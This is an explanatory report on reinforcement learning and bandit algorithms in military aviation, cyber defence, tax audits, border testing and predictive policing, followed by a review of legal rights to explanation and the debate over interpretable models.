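DARPA said after the 2022 flights that the teams had met no major problems but had seen "some differences" from the simulations, which it did not list. Shield AI gives one example. On early flights, the test pilots found that the agent closed too aggressively when moving in for a gunshot, which made the engagement hard to manage. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance from the target. Engineers added the rule to the training as a constraint, and the company says precision and safety improved at the next test event.

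The simulator had not flagged the behaviour as a fault, because the reward counted hits and an agent that rushed in could score them. An experienced person in the cockpit had to object. The remedy was also a human rule, in words any pilot would understand, although the policy trained to follow it was still a neural network.

### Measuring whether pilots trust the agent

Under ACE, the human was to manage the wider battle while the agent flew, so a pilot who did not trust the agent enough to stop watching it would gain little from it. DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution* lists measuring, calibrating, increasing and predicting human trust among the programme's aims. Calibrating trust differs from increasing it, because it means lowering trust when pilots trust an agent too much.

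Some of this research took place at the University of Iowa in two-seat L-29 training jets, with cockpit sensors that recorded the pilot's physical responses. *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes a live-flight experiment in which nine pilots carried out a mission management task while an autonomous agent controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded three possible signs of trust: whether the pilot disengaged the agent, how much the pilot looked back to check on it, and the pilot's mental workload. They compared these with answers to conventional questions about trust.

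The measures are sensible but ambiguous, because a pilot who seldom checks the agent may have good grounds for confidence or may be too busy to look. Highland and colleagues say future work still has to sort measured trust into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. That would require an independent measure of the agent's reliability, and the unpublished dogfight results would be an obvious place to start.

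*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), a follow-up partly funded by ACE, tested an aid that helps pilots divide their attention between the agent and other tasks. With the aid, pilots did their tasks better, reported more trust and had a lower mental workload. The agents in this experiment only appeared to control the aircraft, so the result concerns cockpit design and does not show whether a real agent would deserve the extra trust.

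### Real sensors and longer ranges

The early X-62A flights did not include real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents or any mission beyond air-to-air combat, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a test pilot for remotely piloted aircraft. Later programmes have begun to fill some of these gaps, although the public accounts are often vaguer about the AI.

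VENOM, a joint project of DARPA and the US Air Force, fits ordinary F-16s with a kit that lets software fly them without changing the jets' core software. Pilots began check flights in June 2026, and an AI agent took control in the air about a month later (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*). A pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) does not say whether the agent learned by RL. The flights mainly tested the aircraft as a host for agents. DARPA plans to use the fleet to test several agents at once in fights beyond visual range, where opponents find each other by sensor and fire missiles from a distance. Valpiani, by then a general and the DARPA manager in charge, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI in real warfare.

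In eight flights in April 2026, an agent flying the X-62A made 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet, steering by live data from an infrared pod. The Air Force did not disclose the flights until 4 August, according to D'Urso (2026) in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. Earlier tests had relied more on simulated information about the target, according to Ryan (2026) in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. The flights are progress on the first of the gaps. It is less clear whether they help with uncooperative opponents, because Ryan does not say whether the T-38 tried to get away.

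In the official account of the intercepts, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, Kohler does not identify the training method or the person who could take over. The X-62A usually carries test pilots who can disengage the agent, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (February 2026).

The clearest case of RL in air combat beyond visual range comes from Sweden. On 28 May and 3 June 2025, Centaur, an agent from the German defence company Helsing, controlled a Saab Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea. Helsing (2025) says that Centaur uses self-play RL, in which an agent improves by fighting versions of itself, and that a safety pilot was available. By the third flight, it faced a crewed Gripen D. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that Saab varied the starting distance, speed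 and angle, and in some runs switched off the data from command and control to test the agent without it. Centaur flew the manoeuvres and then cued the pilot to fire simulated weapons.

Switching off a data source is a direct test of robustness, and few public accounts of air combat agents describe such a test. Saab's chief innovation officer, Marcus Wandt, concluded from the flights that it is "not a given" that a human pilot would beat an opponent with AI support. He may be right, but his company sells the aircraft and TWZ reports no scores.

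Saab has since flown its own agents on the Gripen E, again beyond visual range. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (November 2026) says the agents accumulated millions of simulated flight hours and learned by having their actions evaluated against set objectives. That sounds like RL, but the article mentions only "various AI techniques". It also does not say who could take over from the agents.

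### In service, on trial and out of sight

AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, but these flights are still tests. The X-62A and the VENOM jets are test aircraft, and Centaur flew in a development project. The US Air Force hopes to apply lessons from them to its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fight alongside crewed jets. In 2024, it expected to field more than a thousand of these drones within a decade.

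Fighters already carry automation that can overrule a pilot. The F-16's collision avoidance system takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground or another aircraft and the pilot is not reacting, and Valpiani credits it with saving a number of lives. But it has one narrow job, and engineers specified its behaviour in advance, so there is no learned behaviour to interpret.

Secrecy limits what outsiders can conclude about the learned agents. Officials refused to give the win–loss record of the 2023 dogfights, citing classification, and said only that the agents "performed well in general". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an agent that won 90% of its simulated fights came close to that rate in the air. Hefron argued that asking who won misses the point of the tests, which is fair for flights whose main purpose was safety. When Jeter and colleagues doubted the AI Clinician,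 they could build their own version from hospital records and argue with its makers in print, but no outside group can do the same for the X-62A. Deployments could also be secret, so the absence of an announced one is weaker evidence that none exists than it would be in a hospital.

### Defending computer networks

Defending a computer network is a natural problem for RL because attacks can come at any hour and the defender's choices affect what the attacker can do next. Researchers can also practise without risk in a simulated network. The best-known public tests are the CAGE Challenges, which a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States began in 2021.

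In the first challenge, an attacker starts with access to one user's computer in a simulated network of 13 machines and tries to reach a server that runs essential operations. At each step the defending agent can examine a machine, remove malicious software or restore the machine to a clean state. It loses points for every machine the attacker controls and many more if the attacker disrupts the essential server. It also loses points for restoring a machine, since that interrupts someone's work. Without this penalty, the agent could simply restore a machine at every step.

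Myles Foley, Chris Hicks and colleagues trained a hierarchical agent for this task in 2022. The challenge used two scripted attackers, one that was given the network's layout and headed straight for the server, and one that explored the network as it went. The team trained one defending policy against each attacker, plus a controller that chose which policy to use. The AlphaDogfight runner-up had a similar design.

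It also suits the contest, perhaps too well, because a real attacker is not one of two known opponents and will change tactics after meeting resistance. The simulator also reduces an intrusion to a few possible moves and leaves out most of the ordinary traffic in which a real one would hide. The experiment showed that RL can learn a sensible defence in a small game with known opponents. It did not put an agent in charge of a working network, so nobody had to decide who could overrule the agent.

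### Planning and wargaming

RL can also help planners prepare operations. An agent plays a simulated scenario many thousands of times, and planners study what it learned to do. It might find a better tactic, or a use for an aircraft or ship that nobody had considered. The agent controls nothing outside the simulation, and a person decides whether to adopt the idea.

The agent provides a course of action without a reason. Defence researchers who have studied explainable RL in operational scenarios regard this as a major barrier to adoption. They start from the roles of the people in the decision process, because people in different roles need different explanations. An analyst who maintains the simulation may want to know which inputs drove a move, to check for errors. A planner may want to know which enemy actions the agent predicted, and a commander may want to know what changes would make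 the plan fail.

The case for explanation is stronger here than in a dogfight. Planners have hours or days to read one, and they hope for surprising tactics, but a surprising tactic may also come from a flaw in the simulation, like the artefacts that worried Javorsek. If an agent wins by sending its tankers close to the enemy coast, it may have found a clever use of fuel, or the simulated enemy may have no missiles that can reach a tanker. The score is the same in both cases, so planners have to find out why the move worked before they can use it.

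## What has reinforcement learning done in law and public enforcement?

The best-known algorithms in criminal justice produce risk scores and do not use RL. COMPAS, the tool at issue in the Wisconsin sentencing case State v. Loomis, estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. A judge may consider the score, but the software does not choose the sentence, and it is not trained with rewards to find which sentences work.

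Enforcement agencies can't check everyone, so they have to learn from their own decisions about whom to check. A tax authority discovers whether a return was honest only by auditing it, and this year's audits shape its choice of whom to audit next. Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beyond Ads*, a survey of such problems in law and public policy, that many agencies already run this kind of learning process without calling it one. They have to divide their effort between exploitation, or checking where past results were best, and exploration, or checking elsewhere to learn what is there.

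### Tax audits as a bandit

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), treats audit selection as a bandit problem. Each tax return is a choice, and the reward is the extra tax that an audit finds. There are far too many returns to try each one, and the same taxpayer may never come up twice. The algorithm therefore assumes that one function links returns to rewards, $r_a = f(x_a)$, where $x_a$ is about 500 facts about return $a$. Auditing one restaurant owner then helps predict what audits of other restaurant owners would find. The IRS must also choose each year's audits in a batch, before it knows how the last batch turned out.

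The model is a bandit because it assumes that an audit does not affect future tax returns. This is a simplification, since people who have been audited may file differently afterwards. The study also leaves out deterrence.

The choice of reward matters here as it does in medicine. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the IRS judged one programme for selecting audits mainly by how many ended with no change to the tax owed, but judged a pilot replacement by the revenue it raised. The first measure ignores the amount of tax involved, so finding a $300 mistake counts as much as finding a $300,000 fraud.

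Tax audits are used to estimate how much tax goes unpaid as well as to collect it. US agencies are legally required to estimate how much money they lose to improper payments, and the IRS also estimates the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay on time. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) puts the gap at $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016. The IRS has traditionally estimated the gap with random research audits (about 15,000 a year at one time) and raised revenue with separate, targeted audits.

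An example with invented numbers shows why targeted audits can't both maximize revenue and measure underpayment across all returns. Suppose an audit would find $10,000 on average in a risky group of 1,000 returns and $200 on average in the other 9,000, so the true average is $1,180. An agency that can do 100 audits and cares only about revenue uses them all on the risky group and collects $1 million. It learns nothing about the other 9,000 returns, so its audits won't detect a new tax dodge that spreads among them.

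Now suppose the agency moves ten of those audits to ordinary returns, picked at random. It gives up about $98,000. In exchange, it can estimate the average over all $N$ returns by dividing each result by the probability $p_a$ that the agency would select that return:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{audited}} \frac{r_a}{p_a}$$

Each audit of a risky return stands for about 11 returns and each audit of an ordinary one for 900, and the estimate comes out at $1,180 on average. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is unbiased, meaning right on average over many samples, as long as every return has a known chance of selection above zero. An estimate from a single sample can still be far off. If one of the ten ordinary audits found $20,000, the estimate would jump to about $2,960.

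### What the random audits cost

Henderson and colleagues tested several methods on the results of real random audits from 2006 to 2014. In each simulated year, the algorithm could select 600 of more than 10,000 returns for audit, and received the results a year late. The greedy method always selected the returns with the highest predicted reward. Another method selected about a tenth of its audits at random and based the estimate only on those. Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, groups returns by predicted reward and samples more often from the high groups, but gives every return some chance of selection.

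| Method | Tax found | Bias of estimate | Spread of estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| About a tenth random | $41.3M | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

(The spread is the standard deviation across 20 repeated runs. The small biases in the unbiased methods come from chance.)

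Adaptive Bin Sampling raised about $2.1 million (5%) less revenue than the greedy method, though the confidence intervals overlap, so the true difference may be smaller. Exploration did not raise revenue in this experiment. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the greedy method explored by accident, because its predictions were often wrong and the mix of returns changed from year to year. Accidental exploration might not be enough with a larger population and budget. The methods that found more tax also tended to select people with higher incomes for audit.

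When bias and spread are combined, the typical error is about 19% for the greedy estimate and 31% for the unbiased estimate from Adaptive Bin Sampling, so the greedy estimate would often be closer to the truth in a single year. The case for the unbiased method is that its errors cancel out over several years and shrink with more audits. The greedy method's bias may do neither, and nobody can measure it from the greedy audits alone. Henderson and colleagues consider estimates without a guarantee of unbiasedness unacceptable for many public purposes.

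Tax is a fairly easy case, because auditors can count the reward in dollars. Restaurant inspections are harder to score consistently. Henderson and colleagues note in their survey that two health inspectors can give the same restaurant very different scores, so an algorithm rewarded for finding violations would send more visits to the areas where the strictest inspectors work. Feedback can also be slow. In Brazil, a predictive model would have caught nearly twice as much local corruption as the federal agency's random audits, but such audits can take years, and officials change their behaviour in the meantime. Those under inspection can also exploit the algorithm. If a group of similar firms fought every audit hard enough, it might learn that auditing them never recovers enough money to be worthwhile and leave the whole group alone.

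### Two districts with equal crime

Police patrols can create a stronger feedback loop, because the record of crime depends partly on where the police go. PredPol, a product that the Los Angeles police and others have used, predicts where incidents will occur from where they occurred before. It is not an RL system, but if a force sends patrols where the forecast is highest and adds what they find to the data, the forecasts and patrols together behave much like a greedy bandit.

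*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this loop with a simple model. For example, two districts, East and West, might have exactly the same amount of crime and share one officer. Each day the officer goes to one district, chosen with probability proportional to its recorded incidents, and adds any new incident to the record. By chance, East starts with three recorded incidents and West with one.

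The officer now goes East three days out of four. Since crime is equal in the two districts, about three-quarters of newly recorded incidents will also come from East. The record therefore seems to confirm that East has three times as much crime, and nothing in the process moves it back towards an even split. Ensign and colleagues show that East's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting counts. With counts of three and one, the probability that the share ends up below $x$ is $x^3$. East therefore has a seven in eight chance of getting more than half of the patrols in the long run, and a 27% chance of getting more than nine-tenths. If the force instead always patrolled the district with more recorded incidents, it would never send an officer to West again.

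A small real difference in crime between areas has a worse effect. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in East and an 11% chance in West. West should get 52% of the patrols. But the odds that the next recorded incident comes from West are 1.1 times the current odds of a patrol going there, so each round of data shifts the record further toward West, which in the long run gets every patrol.

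Ensign and colleagues propose a correction based on the same idea as the weighting of audits. If patrols go to East 90% of the time, the force would discard 90% of the incidents they find there and only 10% of those they find in West. The two districts then contribute equally to the data when crime is equal. In simulations with drug-use estimates for two areas of Oakland, California, the uncorrected model sent all patrols to the busier area, which should have received 57%. With the correction, its share settled near 57%.

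### How strong is the loop in practice?

Victims and witnesses account for about 80% of crime reports, and police on the scene for about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). Reports from residents don't depend on where patrols went, so they weaken the feedback loop. If these reports get half the weight in the Oakland example, Ensign and colleagues' equation puts the busier area's share at about 60%, only three points too high. The loop should be weakest for crimes such as burglary and strongest for drug offences, which seldom have a victim who calls the police.

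That calculation wrongly assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate. In a simulation of Bogotá, Akpinar and colleagues found that models trained on victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where people report less, so discarding patrol data does not fix the problem. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a way to flag districts whose records look unusual compared with those of similar districts, but the method cannot estimate how much crime goes unreported.

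In a field trial in Los Angeles, Brantingham and colleagues compared days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts did, and found no significant racial difference in arrests. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) object that the trial did not examine where police concentrate after the algorithm has been used for a long time, which is when a feedback loop would show.

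In their own study, they used 300-day simulations of Baltimore to compare predictive policing with the older practice of sending officers to past hot spots. Both produced feedback loops. Predictive policing was more accurate and on average less biased over the period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the long run. In some runs the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, the reverse of what earlier work on Oakland had found. A city therefore can't assume that dropping the algorithm would prevent feedback loops, or that another city's results apply to it.

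Researchers have trained RL agents to plan patrols. One agent is rewarded when a patrol is present at a crime and penalized when a crime happens with no patrol nearby. If its crime data came from patrol records, the agent would never be penalized for a crime that nobody recorded. Most of the patrol studies that Semsar and colleagues review do not address fairness, although one adds a reward for even coverage.

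### May the state experiment on people?

Random selection is the remedy for blind spots in all of these cases, but it burdens people the state has no reason to suspect. The research audits went through returns almost line by line, and in the tax experiment more than half of the randomly selected audits found less than $200. Critics have long objected to this burden on honest taxpayers, and some evidence suggests that a fruitless audit makes people less compliant later. Unlike patients invited to join a trial, taxpayers can't decline to take part. American courts can also set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", although how far that standard applies to algorithms is still debated.

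An agency that never samples at random, however, cannot know what it is missing or give Congress a sound estimate of it. Deterrence also needs some uncertainty, because people who know that nobody will audit them may stop complying. A random sample provides evidence about whether the selection algorithm works, and it singles nobody out for their income or address.

Targeted selection burdens innocent people too. In the experiment, 36.5% of the greedy method's audits found almost nothing. Adaptive Bin Sampling raised that share to 37.6%, or about seven more such audits a year out of 600. That seems a reasonable burden to impose in order to know the state of the whole population. The argument gets much weaker as the burden grows, and it would not justify detaining people at random to learn who is dangerous.

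Greece has tried exploration on people at a national scale. From August to the end of October 2020, a bandit system called Eva chose which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. It grouped travellers into types, mostly by country and region of origin, and sent most tests to the types with the highest estimated infection rates. It also tested types about which it knew little, because an outbreak among them would otherwise go unseen. Those selected had to isolate for a day or two while they waited for the result. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that in the peak season Eva caught 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. (They calculated the comparison by reweighting Eva's own tests and did not run a trial.)

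The exploratory tests were the hardest part to defend because they looked like a waste of scarce supplies. The designers therefore chose a method that gives each type of traveller a single risk score, combining the estimated infection rate with the uncertainty about it. They could then show officials that the infection rate of a type with few past tests might be much higher than the estimate. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, describe this transparency as crucial to winning officials' trust.

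### What courts and agencies use now

Eva, the clearest public case of a state using RL to make decisions about individuals, was a health measure. No public source shows a court using RL to decide bail, sentences or parole, or an enforcement agency using it to choose whom to audit, inspect or arrest. Courts do deal with a relative of RL called active learning, in which software picks the documents that lawyers should review next in a large lawsuit and learns from each of their answers.

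The IRS has come fairly close to using reinforcement learning to select audits. Henderson and colleagues wrote that the agency would not use any of their models directly, though related research was informing its methods. Since tax year 2020, the IRS has relied entirely on AI models to help select returns for its research audits. According to the GAO, one sample of 1,500 returns is drawn at random within groups that the models form to reveal new kinds of error, and another sample of 2,500 targets returns with a high expected tax change. The first sample resembles exploration in reinforcement learning, and the second resembles exploitation. But the GAO describes predictive models combined with random draws, and does not mention a policy that learns from reward.

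A drawback of the smaller research audit samples is that they include fewer than 500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, down from more than 2,500. The IRS also dropped the old method before it had evaluated the new one. By August 2025 it had documented most of the design, but officials had said in May that work on a process for validating the models was on hold.

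The IRS has moved away from using past audit outcomes to train the models that select its ordinary audits. TIGTA (2025), the Treasury's inspector general for tax, reports that the new models train on current returns instead, and recommends that the agency use audit outcomes to improve them. Other systems may exist that have not been made public. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, of which 65 were too sensitive to report publicly or exempt as research.

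## Why do these sectors ask for explanations before adoption?

Hospitals, armed forces and courts often ask for the kind of transparency that Eva's designers credit with winning officials' trust. The argument for it usually runs like this:

1. When a decision can do grave harm, some person must be accountable for it.
2. That person must be able to find errors in the decision and answer for them.
3. Tests cannot cover every case that the system will meet.
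4. The basis of the decision must therefore be open to inspection.

Step 1 is a moral claim, and parts of it are also law. Nobody can punish a neural network or get an apology from it, so only a person can answer for its decisions.

Step 2 is partly moral, because it is unfair to blame a doctor for an error they had no way of noticing. It is also partly empirical, because a doctor who can see the basis for a dose may still miss what is wrong with it.

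Step 3 is an empirical claim, and it is hard to dispute for RL. A team with enough time could check the AI Clinician's recommended dose in each of its 750 states. But a three-day stay has 18 four-hour steps, which allows more than $10^{51}$ sequences of states. Most are medically impossible, but the rest are still far too many to test.

Step 4 follows from the other three only if inspection catches errors that tests miss and no other safeguard would work as well, which are empirical questions. The X-62A flights are a difficult case for this argument, because the safety trips and the pilots kept the risk low even though nobody could read the agents' neural networks. The argument for inspection is therefore strongest where no such backup exists, or where the person affected is entitled to a reason even if the decision was correct.

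### What each person needs to know

A doctor has to judge when to override the program, and often knows things the program does not, such as that a pressure sensor has been sticking all morning. A doctor who can see that the recommended dose depends mainly on that sensor knows to disregard it, but could not tell this from the dose alone. Rudin and colleagues describe a related problem in fertility clinics, where black-box models help determine which embryos become children. Staff cannot easily detect the models' errors as they happen, so a clinic may have to adopt the same working environment as the clinics that supplied the training data to keep its cases similar to theirs.

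A commander has to foresee what a system will do. The law of war requires commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians before an attack, and US policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A reliable general account of the system's behavior, given in advance, would help commanders make these judgments. For example, it could state the conditions under which a drone will break off a pursuit. An explanation of why the drone fired, produced afterward, helps an inquiry but comes too late to inform the commander's decision.

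Intelligence analysts have more time, but they have little data. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Explainable AI* (2021) describes research on detecting nuclear weapons programmes. There have been few such programmes for a system to learn from. Mark Greaves, a scientist at the laboratory, said such a system must at least produce explanations, so that people can check its conclusions and use their own expertise to make up for gaps in its training. Greaves was talking about predictions, but the same reasoning applies to an air combat agent that has never met a real enemy, although a pilot in a dogfight would have no time to check its conclusions.

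Some of the demand for explanations in national security is really a demand for reliability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that federal agencies prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes work, and count a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost. In support, it quotes the National Security Commission on AI, which warned in 2021 that leaders will not adopt systems that routinely fail to work as designed or are dangerously unpredictable. Interpretable systems can also fail in these ways. A three-line dosing rule, for example, is easy to read but fails as soon as a sensor sticks. The Commission's warning therefore supports demands for robustness at least as well as demands for explanation.

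A defendant who wants to contest a legal decision needs to know which facts counted, in order to argue that one of them is false or should not have counted. Showing that the software is right about most people does not answer that challenge. COMPAS can require more than 130 entries for each defendant, and Rudin and colleagues report that typing errors in such inputs may have led to extra years in prison for some people.

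### Courts and the right to an explanation

*State v. Loomis* shows how little explanation a defendant may get of a risk score used in sentencing. Prosecutors in Wisconsin linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, rated him a high risk, and the judge referred to its scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not challenge their accuracy because the tool's developer kept the formula secret.

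The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's objection in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers that went into the score, even though neither he nor the court could see how the software weighed them. Judges in the state may consider such scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Each report that contains a score must also carry written warnings, including one that the formula is secret. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

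The warnings may make a judge more cautious, but they give a defendant no basis for a challenge. Defendants who check their answers can find a typing error, but they can't tell whether the formula gives an accurate answer far too much weight.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under Article 15, people can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) that it does.

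The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an unfavourable automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that it had given equal weight to certain facts about her, yet the score it sent her implied very good credit. An Austrian court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the year around her assessment.

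The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the computation would meet that standard, and the complexity of the system does not excuse its operator from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

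The Court also dealt with secrecy, which had defeated Loomis's challenge. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court held that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

The ruling does not outlaw opaque models, because an operator can change one entry, run the model again and report the new result without being able to read the network. But the words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation that doesn't match what the model did, and the agency's account of equal weighting appears to have been one.

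These rules may still apply when a human approves the machine's output. In the earlier *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to deal with someone, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. By analogy, a policy's recommendation might itself count as an automated decision if an official approves nearly everything the policy recommends.

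Article 22 of the GDPR gives people weaker protection against automated decisions by the state. It guarantees a bank's customers the right to contest such a decision, but when a law authorises the decision, it leaves that law to provide suitable safeguards. Police and criminal courts come under a separate directive.

These rules may change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. An early draft from the Council of the EU dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, by the campaign group EDRi. The Council then announced its position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The amendments were still proposals in mid-November, when Turki (2026) wrote *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*.

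### Duties on those who build and use the systems

The EU's AI Act places its duties mainly on the companies that develop "high-risk" systems and the organisations that use them. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's current text, requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, robustness and known risks. The instructions must include information that helps to explain the output only "where applicable", so some systems may come with little explanation.

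*Article 14*, from the same European Commission text, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override it and stop it. They must also be helped to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. *Article 86*, also from the European Commission, applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions in which a human took part, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

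Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from August 2026, but standards and national regulators were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include law enforcement and the administration of justice, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. For AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. A type of system already on the market by the date that applies to it does not have to meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly.

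Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the delayed provisions, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has delayed the rules that define them. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can rely on the right before December 2027.

The Act also covers these systems unevenly. A sepsis dosing program would normally count as a medical device, so its makers would have to be transparent with the hospital from 2028, but the patient would have no right to an explanation under Article 86, which applies only to systems listed in Annex III. The Act's preamble excludes administrative tax proceedings from the law enforcement category, so an algorithm that selects tax audits may avoid the high-risk rules. Systems built solely for military use are exempt from the Act.

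In the United States, developers of software that advises clinicians have a regulatory incentive to make its recommendations explainable. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. In its guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks developers to describe the software's logic and data in plain language. It considers software for urgent decisions unsuitable for the exemption because clinicians have too little time to review the recommendations. An opaque dosing policy is still legal, but its developer has to satisfy the FDA's requirements for medical devices.

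The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Under the traceability principle, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was built and how it operates, and others should be able to audit its methods, data sources and documentation. This requires good records and trained staff. Detailed logs of an agent's training and tests might satisfy the principle even if nobody could interpret the agent's policy.

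### Readable models and their critics

Most of these rules do not specify whether an explanation can come from separate software or must come from the model itself. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the model in every case, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead of the model. If the explanation matches the model for nine people in ten, nobody knows which people it is wrong about.

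The news organisation ProPublica built its own approximation of COMPAS, found that race was an important variable in that approximation, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race beyond what age and criminal history would explain. Rudin and colleagues call this faulty logic, since a variable can matter in an approximation without mattering in the original. They do not rule out that COMPAS depends on race, which remains unclear because its formula is secret.

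Rudin also argues that opaque models are often unnecessary. Three simple rules predict rearrest within two years about as accurately as COMPAS. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and they predict no arrest for everyone else. Rudin and colleagues say there is no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. For data in tables, such as age or number of past strokes, most methods predict about equally well. When many models fit the data nearly as well as the best one, some of them are likely to be simple. Opaque networks have an advantage with images and sound, but Rudin and colleagues argue that designers can build interpretable networks for those too.

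Rudin proposed that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. This modest rule does not settle what to do when the black box performs better.

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks that in such a case medicine should take the better results. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. Medical theories have often been plausible but wrong, so a convincing rationale is weaker evidence than a good trial. On this view, doctors can answer for a decision by showing that careful studies support the method, even if they can't inspect how it works.

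In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam doubt that present explanation methods can reassure anyone about an individual decision. A heat map may show that a model used the right part of an X-ray, but not whether it responded to the tumour or to something irrelevant in the same place. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume that the model used what a doctor would have used. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, and would keep explanation methods mainly for developers looking for faults across many cases.

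Their criticism does not apply to Rudin's three rules, which need no separate explanation. The two papers largely agree about post-hoc methods but differ on what should replace them.

### From one prediction to a series of actions

Both replies apply best to systems that make one prediction at a time, such as a diagnosis from a scan. London's comparison with drugs still partly holds for RL, because a randomised trial can compare a whole dosing policy with ordinary care. If more patients survive under the policy, researchers can tell that it helped on average without having to interpret it.

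But a doctor who prescribes aspirin knows exactly what the patient will take, even if nobody knows why it works. With an opaque vasopressor policy, the doctor understands the drug fairly well but can't predict how much of it the policy will give. An aspirin tablet is also the same for everyone, while the policy may act quite differently in a rare state. If a state arises in one stay in 10,000, a trial that treats 3,000 patients with the policy has about a 74% chance of including no patient who enters it.

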